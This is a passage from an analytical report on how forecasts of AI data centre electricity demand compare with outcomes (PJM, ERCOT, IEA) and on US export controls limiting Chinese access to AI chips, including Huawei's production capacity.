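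If a developer requested 1,000 megawatts, PJM would count 700. If demand rose evenly over the 36 months, PJM would expect 233 megawatts after one year and 467 after two. It would reduce these figures further for a less certain project, according to the chance of completion.

PJM still expects rapid growth over ten years, with the summer peak rising by 65.7 GW by 2036 and yearly energy use by 582 TWh. Spread evenly over the year, 582 TWh is 66.4 GW, almost the same as the increase in the peak. PJM therefore expects the added demand to be nearly constant, unlike demand for air conditioning, so plants that run only on hot afternoons won't be enough to meet it.

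ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecast that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, compared with a Texas record at the time of 85.5 GW (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). State rules required ERCOT to use the projects that utilities reported, including some supported only by a letter from a company officer. FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* attributes more than 235 GW of the 2032 figure to data centres.

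When ERCOT published the forecast, it said it believed the figure was "higher than expected future load growth". By late July its chief executive was telling state senators to expect about 175 GW in 2032, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026). That is less than half the earlier figure, though conditions in Texas had barely changed in the three months between the two.

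ERCOT used the same method to forecast demand of up to 112 GW for 2026, but considered that very unlikely and adjusted it to between 90 and 98 GW, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). Demand in July peaked at 91.1 GW, according to ERCOT's operational overview for that month. The ratio of actual to forecast demand is therefore at least 0.81 for the original forecast and 0.97 for the middle of the adjusted range. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reported a record in August, so both ratios may end slightly higher.

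### Why requests exceed what developers will build

A company looking for a site doesn't know which utility will connect it soonest, so it may apply to several and keep only one. If it applies in five places for a single 500-megawatt data centre, the utilities together record 2,500 megawatts of demand. Chip buyers double-order for the same reason, but an application usually costs much less than a chip order. Land speculators also apply, because a site with an approved connection is worth more.

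In its monthly report for April 2026, ERCOT counted 445.8 GW of large loads at every stage from application to operation. No technical studies had been submitted for 321 GW, or 72% of the total. ERCOT was reviewing another 93.7 GW, and 22 GW had met the main planning requirements. Only 5.9 GW was running, with 3.2 GW more approved to start. Data centres made up almost 90% of the queue, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*.

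A rough cost check shows that the totals are unrealistic. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 235 GW of data centres in Texas would cost $8.9 trillion, while analysts expect the five largest cloud companies to spend a little over $1 trillion a year worldwide in the late 2020s. Britain has a similar queue. The 140 data centres that developers have proposed there could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

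Even genuine data centre projects often get a larger connection than they need at first and add servers gradually, according to the IEA. PJM's stricter rules addressed both oversized and speculative requests, and POWER Magazine reported that they had filtered out speculative or duplicate requests, mainly from data centres.

ERCOT offered its regulator two ways to correct its forecast. One was to reduce the requests according to how many earlier projects had connected on time. The regulator chose the other, a new process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies the most advanced projects together. In its monthly report for June 2026, ERCOT said it expected more than 100 GW of about 450 GW to qualify.

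Past completion rates are based on real outcomes, but a project delayed by a late transformer lowers the demand forecast in the same way as one its developer abandoned. Batch Zero removes immature projects but doesn't establish that the rest will have customers, so if several developers plan mature projects to serve the same future AI users, ERCOT will count them all.

### Older forecasts that were far too high

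Overestimates of computers' electricity use are older than AI data centres. Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming* (*Forbes*, 1999) that it was reasonable to project that half of America's electricity would power the digital economy within a decade. They started from an estimate that computers and the internet already used 13%. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the figure was about 3%, even with telephone equipment and electronics factories included. Data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010, and adding the computers in homes and offices leaves the total far below half.

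A more careful forecast was also too high. The US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress in 2007 that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if recent trends continued. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used about 70 TWh in 2014.

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, explained why use had stopped growing. They estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same period the number of computing tasks they ran, measured in standard units, rose 6.5-fold. The electricity used per task therefore fell by about 20% a year, for several reasons:

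- Processors needed about a quarter as much electricity per computation, partly because they drew less power when idle.
- Each server ran about five times as many tasks. Software let several customers share a machine that would otherwise have sat mostly idle.
- Storage used about a ninth as much power per terabyte.
- Companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which waste much less electricity on cooling.

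Some of these savings can't happen again on the same scale. Operators already try to keep AI chips busy, so sharing them more efficiently would save less. A data centre that uses only 10% more electricity than its computers can't cut its electricity use by more than about a tenth by improving its cooling.

The energy efficiency of chips is still improving, and faster than before. By Epoch AI's figures, servers with Nvidia's GB200 deliver about 3.6 times as much computing power per megawatt as those with the A100, which came out about four years earlier, a gain of nearly 40% a year. But AI computing power has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, whereas computing tasks grew only about 26% a year between 2010 and 2018. Efficiency gains could offset almost all of that earlier growth, but they fall far short of offsetting the growth in AI computing power.

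Better software saves electricity too. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering all the world's ordinary internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. But it also says that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Electricity demand would be flat again, as it was in the 2010s, only if people stopped finding such uses or money for new chips ran out.

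In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, but its later estimate for 2018 was already 76 TWh. The projection was too low because it extended a period of flat demand. The 2007 forecast had erred in the other direction by extending a period of fast growth.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome or revision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
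| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Digital economy's share of US electricity, about 2010 | 50% | Well below 10% | Below 0.2 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | US data centres in 2011 | More than 100 TWh | About 70 TWh | 0.7 or less |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2016 | US data centres in 2020 | 73 TWh | 76 TWh by 2018 | Above 1 |
| PJM, early 2025 | Large loads in four zones, July 2025 | 7.6 GW | 8.2 GW | 1.08 |
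| ERCOT, April 2026 | Texas peak in 2026 | Up to 112 GW | At least 91.1 GW | At least 0.81 |
| ERCOT, April 2026 | Texas peak in 2032 | 368 GW | 175 GW (July 2026 revision) | 0.48 so far |
| IEA, April 2025 | World's data centres in 2030 | 945 TWh | 950 TWh (April 2026 revision) | 1.01 so far |

### Whether counting servers misses demand for inference

A forecast of electricity use based on server shipments can be accurate and still leave out most of the demand for computing. If chip production is limited, electricity use will depend on how many chips are made, even if customers want more computing. The forecast will also reflect chip makers' errors, since a company that underestimates orders will ship too few servers or have to revise its plans.

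A forecast can instead start from the work that AI might do. Suppose customers paid AI developers $5 trillion a year, about 5% of the world's economic output, and the developers spent half of it on compute. At Amodei's figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that $2.5 trillion would pay for 167 to 250 GW of data centres. Running constantly, they would use roughly 1,500 to 2,200 TWh a year, around twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

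This is a useful warning against treating 950 TWh as a ceiling, but it doesn't include a date. Customers might reach that level of spending in 2030, in 2040 or never. A planner who ordered power plants based on this warning would be making the same kind of bet as Huber and Mills.

Chip sales are a firmer reason to think the IEA's forecast may be too low. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, manufacturers will have sold chips with the computing power of about 138 million H100s by the end of 2027. If these chips were as efficient as the GB200 on average, ran at an average load of 80%, and needed 20% more power for cooling and losses, they would use about 960 TWh a year. If they were twice as efficient, they would use 480 TWh.

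The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while use at all data centres rises by 465 TWh. Unless other data centres use less in 2030 than they do now, this implies that AI-focused ones used at most 233 TWh in 2025 and will use at most about 700 TWh in 2030. The chips sold by the end of 2027 might therefore need more electricity than the IEA expects AI to use in 2030. The forecast can still be right if chip sales slow sharply after 2027, as analysts' spending forecasts suggest, or if many chips sit idle until power is available.

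### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A gas power plant in the United States has recently cost roughly $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for the data centre it would supply. At 10% a year for interest and repayment, a spare one-gigawatt plant costs about $250 million a year, while a one-gigawatt data centre that can't run for lack of power wastes something like $10 billion a year.

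By the newsvendor rule, a developer that bore the costs of both shortages and spare power plants would want enough plants that it ran short of power only about one time in forty. A household has less reason to want spare plants, because it helps pay for them through its electricity bill and gains little from the data centre. In much of the United States, regulators let utilities recover approved costs from all their customers, so if the expected data centre never opens, the other customers pay for the plant built to supply it.

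Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh a year, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then spends another $1 billion a year on plants and lines for data centres expected to use 20 TWh. If the data centres open, fixed costs fall to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for all customers. If they don't, fixed costs rise to 11 cents. The IEA similarly says that data centres can lower prices where there is spare capacity and raise them where the grid is tight.

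PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. It bases the amount it buys on its demand forecast, so customers pay before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. The December 2025 auction set a price of about $333 per megawatt per day. At that price, buying the 4,414 megawatts that PJM removed from its 2028 forecast would cost customers about $540 million a year, not counting any effect on the price itself. This is why PJM lets only firm projects influence the auctions.

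### Ways to share the risk

Utilities can charge developers for capacity they request but don't use. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved rules for the utility AEP Ohio that require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. A fall that large suggests that much of the original demand was speculative, though some of the developers who left may have had real plans and gone to a state with easier terms.

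The payments protect other customers only while the contract lasts. A power plant may take 30 years to pay for itself, so households bear the risk again after year 12. Application fees give much less protection. Texas charges at least $100,000 to study a large new load, which may deter a speculator with no money but is trivial next to a data centre worth billions. The same law, passed in 2025, requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not in other states.

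Data centres can also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimated that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly use, equal to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate covers generating capacity, but doesn't show that transmission lines are in the right places.

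This arrangement suits training runs and experiments, which developers can pause or reschedule, better than chatbots and coding agents, whose users want answers immediately. During a compute shortage, pausing even an experiment means losing computing time that developers need, so they will accept interruptions mainly when doing so gets them connected to the grid sooner. The IEA recommends offering that exchange. ERCOT has begun building a system for telling large loads to cut their electricity use, starting with those beside existing power plants.

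Texas had plenty of power when demand set its July record. Cobler reported that the grid had a margin of more than 20 GW at about 5 p.m. on 22 July, largely thanks to solar panels and batteries. But data centres also run after sunset, when solar panels produce no power. In its outlook for July, ERCOT identified 8 to 9 p.m. as an hour of risk, though it put the chance of an emergency below 1%. Planners who forecast only the yearly peak can miss this evening risk.

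Developers who can't wait for a grid connection may build their own gas plants. The IEA finds that these plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because turbines break down and the load varies. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so building a plant may be no faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building.

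### Construction delays and local opposition

ERCOT acknowledges that developers can now build large data centres faster than it can study and approve the transmission lines for them. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lag. Replacing one gigawatt project would take forty 25-megawatt sites, but small sites can often use spare capacity on the local grid.

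In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre's connection request. Projects that don't disclose their owners, finances and water use may be denied (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The order also paused new connections. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The audit may remove many duplicate requests, but it also delays developers who have chips and customers waiting.

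Local opposition has also become an obstacle. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centre projects as concern grows about electricity prices and the environment. The Texas audit also requires developers to disclose how their projects would affect the surrounding community.

A developer that loses one site can look for another. Opposition also makes every site less certain, which gives developers a reason to apply in more places at once. Opposition can therefore increase the requests utilities receive while reducing the electricity data centres end up using.

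## Export controls when demand for computing keeps growing

An American developer that underestimates its computing needs can usually get more compute by paying more, but a Chinese developer often can't because the US government restricts sales of the best AI chips to China. When demand grows quickly, lacking each chip hurts Chinese developers more, but they also gain more by getting around the restrictions or learning to manage without American chips.

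### What the controls cover

The first rules, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and components for making chips and supercomputers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). They restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic and its connections to other chips were fast. Nvidia therefore sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The government restricted such chips a year later.

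In December 2024, two more rules targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. They added 140 organisations to a list of restricted buyers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. They also restricted exports of HBM, the fast memory that leading AI chips need.

In 2026 the United States licensed some sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Each licensed buyer could reportedly have up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

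Chinese companies could still rent newer chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department restricted on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main terms:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to several other countries under American arms embargoes.
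- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence too, unless the customer is an American company.

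A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,832. The threshold is therefore roughly the combined performance of 760 H100s, or of four of Nvidia's GB200 racks.

### How growing demand could strengthen the controls

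A stockpile of chips quickly becomes inadequate as a developer's needs grow. If the need for chips triples every year, a stockpile that covers all of it today will cover a third of the need after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. This assumes the tripling already accounts for more efficient software.

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rules took effect, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for 1 million to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. At about 0.76 H100e per chip, the figure for Huawei's 910C, those chips could have provided 0.8 million to 1.5 million H100e, or between 11% and 23% of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2024. At the recent pace of sales, the same amount will be at most 3% of the total by the end of 2026, when Epoch AI expects the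 stockpile to have run out.

Growing demand for computing also makes it harder to get by with a small number of good chips. A determined smuggler might supply the 25,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, but serving customers takes far more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 840,000 H100s for inference, more than 30 times as many.

But a Chinese developer doesn't have to serve all its users itself. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai let anyone download many of their models, so American companies can run them on chips that the two developers could not buy. In such cases, the controls limit the developer's revenue more than the spread of its models. A government that wants a model for a few thousand analysts also doesn't need hundreds of thousands of chips.

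Scarcity can also make controls more useful to American developers. When factories can't fill every order, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. After the November rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On one index, the rent for Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 by late November. This 7% fall is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because financing and construction delays also affected rents that autumn.

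The trade-off is smaller for an H200 than for a new chip. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, so American developers evidently have less use for old chips. But making more H200s would still use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that could go into newer chips.

### How it could weaken them

The same scarcity makes smuggling more profitable. A B300 rented out all year at $7.19 an hour earns about $63,000. Epoch AI puts the chip's price at roughly $40,000. Someone who paid a smuggler twice that, $80,000, could recover the money in about 15 months, not counting the cost of electricity and other equipment. If rental prices rose by half, they could recover it in about ten months.

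Renting compute abroad was safer than smuggling chips because the law did not limit how much Chinese companies could rent. Cloud providers did not publish how much they supplied, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out, so nobody outside the industry could tell how much compute the controls kept from China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, named Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that cloud companies should have to identify their customers, as banks do.

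The November threshold leaves some room for evasion. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100e in each of twenty data centres and stay below the limit in all of them. This would work much better for answering requests than for training a large model. The provider could not let the sites share work and data through a network, since the rule would then count them together.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. If better software cuts the computation needed for a task about threefold a year, the 760 H100s that the rule allows today will do the work of about 6,800 in two years. The limit will then be too loose if officials want to restrict what a model can do, but it may be stricter than they intended if they want to keep Chinese developers behind, because leading developers' computing power will have grown much more than ninefold at the recent pace. More ordinary businesses would also exceed the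 limit and need licences.

Chinese developers can reduce their need for chips by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. Distillation saves compute because the American developer has already done part of the research, including many failed experiments. It helps less with inference, since the finished model still uses chip time for each answer. American developers can also make distillation harder, as Anthropic did when it cut back sales to distillers.

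### Shortages at Chinese developers

Chinese companies have complained about chip supply for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API because it was short of servers. In November 2025, Alibaba told investors that it couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders.

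Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, said the same month that its 2025 capital spending would be below its earlier guidance because of the limited supply of AI chips. Its forecast ratio for spending was therefore below 1, even though it wanted more chips than it could buy.

Z.ai rationed its service much as Anthropic did. In January 2026 it cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its programming service by 80%, and the next month it raised prices by at least 30%. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research.

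These statements are good evidence of shortages but weaker evidence that export controls caused them. American developers were also limiting usage in those months, and a company that disappoints its investors may prefer to blame a foreign government. But American developers could get more computing power more easily than Chinese ones. Anthropic rented a whole data centre from SpaceX within a month, while Tencent could not fully spend its budget.

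The Business Times, citing people familiar with the two companies, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release needs the same amount of compute and nothing else causes delay, doubling the interval implies that Moonshot gets about half its compute abroad. This inference is rough because the 12 months are a prediction and Moonshot could respond by training smaller models.

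Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but safeguards against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is right, the shortage that delayed GLM-5.5 also encouraged Z.ai to make a much more efficient model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the clampdown on chips and distillation as sudden, so it is too early to see its full effect in finished models.

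### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those chips would provide about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The estimate most favourable to Huawei within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty is 6%.

| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Source of memory |
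|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips thus depend on foreign HBM that Huawei can't easily replace. Using only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, hardly more than its total for 2026. If Chinese developers' needs triple each year, they will need nine times as much new compute in 2028 as in 2026. China's HBM production will grow fast in those two years, but much of the growth will only make up for the exhausted stockpile.

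Smuggling HBM would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, has reported beating the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

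H100e understates how useful some of Huawei's chips are for writing answers. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, instead of about 1%. But Huawei's less mature software probably leaves more of its chips' speed unused than Nvidia's does.

Satellite images allow a partial check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to tell which buildings were running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with chips it had sold about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of 81,000 H100e for the site, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 14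 times as much computing power.

Huawei's Horinger site draws 170 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with an average of 917 across OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, growing about 1.4x a year. Huawei could be growing faster elsewhere, but slow growth at a flagship site fits the estimate that chips are scarce. It fits less well with a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs.

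China seems to have enough data centres that its companies could probably install more chips quickly if they arrived. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 GW expected in the United States by the end of 2026. That is over 40% of the US figure, a much larger proportion than Huawei's share of chip production.

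DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. The Financial Times reported at the time that DeepSeek still used Ascend chips for inference. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for several more years, but would accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they had to.

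### A small lag with far fewer chips

Chinese models are closer to the American ones than one might expect from these hardware figures. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

A lag of months is compatible with a large shortage of compute because the best models improve so quickly. Suppose a developer has 1/*k* as much training compute as the leader but equally good methods. If computing power and better methods together multiply the effective compute of leading models by *g* each year, the developer will be behind by

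ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by another 6 each year, so *g* is 5 × 6 = 30. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about eight months behind. If leading developers stopped increasing their training compute and only their methods improved, *g* would be 6 and the lag would be 15 months.

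The measured lag is therefore poor evidence that chip controls have failed. It is also poor evidence that they cause most of the delay, since researchers' skill, data and distillation all affect it. The measurements cover years when Chinese developers could rent foreign chips without a limit. The lag on tests also doesn't measure how many customers a developer can serve, which may be where the chip shortage hurts most.

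### The argument over chip sales

Supporters of the controls expect growing demand to make the controls more effective. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse as models need more compute. It warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures broadly support this, since three million H200s have about as much computing power as three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

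It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is harder to defend, because a hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's output for 2026. The claim could hold only if the starting figure were much smaller, such as the roughly 115,000 H100e that Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone.

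In 2025, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure, arguing that they had deprived American companies of a large market and pushed China to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes the related argument that Chinese chips and efficient, freely downloadable models could move the centre of AI development towards China. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but there is some support for its argument. Z.ai's smaller model is the kind of response Nvidia predicted, and DeepSeek might never have tried to train on Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's software also find its faults, which helps Huawei improve it.

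Lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily stop this. The Chinese government approves H200 imports case by case and wants domestic chip makers to succeed. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July even though Washington had licensed more buyers. Beijing was evidently willing to leave Chinese developers short of chips. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, published by the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware but many inference tasks do not.

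Nvidia has become more cautious since Huang's resignation. It set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

A quantity of chips that hardly matters to Nvidia's other customers can matter a great deal in China. The last licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion of Nvidia's older data centre products in one quarter, about 2% of the company's revenue. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. They would provide around 1.5% of the computing power Nvidia makes in an average quarter of 2026, but about 40% of what Huawei makes in a quarter.

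### What a million exported chips would do

Suppose American officials are deciding whether to let China buy a million H200s, or about 1 million H100e, in 2028. They need to know how short of compute Chinese developers will be. Assume that those developers needed as much new compute in 2026 as Huawei made, 880,000 H100e, and that Huawei will make 1 million in 2028. The figure for 2026 demand is deliberately low, and the example leaves out other Chinese manufacturers, smuggling and chips rented abroad.

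| Yearly growth in need | New compute needed in 2028 (million H100e) | Shortage without exports (million) | Exported chips put to use (million) | Shortage with exports (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5x | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2x | 3.52 | 2.52 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 3x | 7.92 | 6.92 | 1 | 5.92 |

Suppose Chinese developers' computing needs triple each year. They would use every one of a million exported chips, which would double the new compute available to them that year but fill only about a seventh of China's shortage. An official who expected no growth in needs would think the exports harmless, because China would already have enough chips. An official who expected growth of 1.5x would make the opposite mistake, believing that the exports would end the shortage and with it the effect of the controls.

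So a low demand forecast can make the same exports look either irrelevant or decisive. It is safer to compare them with the compute that China and its competitors would otherwise have. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If its factories were already at full capacity, selling a million of those to China would reduce other customers' supply by about 1%. It would also reduce their advantage over Huawei's customers in new compute from roughly 100:1 to about 50:1. Those ratios would be the same whether China's compute needs doubled or tripled each year.

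Demand still matters for enforcement. If developers needed 1.98 million H100e and the supply were 1 million, prices would rise to about 1.9 times their original level, using the price elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for tokens. If developers needed 7.92 million, prices would rise to about 6.6 times that level. Demand for chips may respond to price differently than demand for tokens, and prices that high would also lead developers to give up many projects. But officials who expected the smaller shortage would probably hire too few inspectors for the smuggling that the larger one would encourage.
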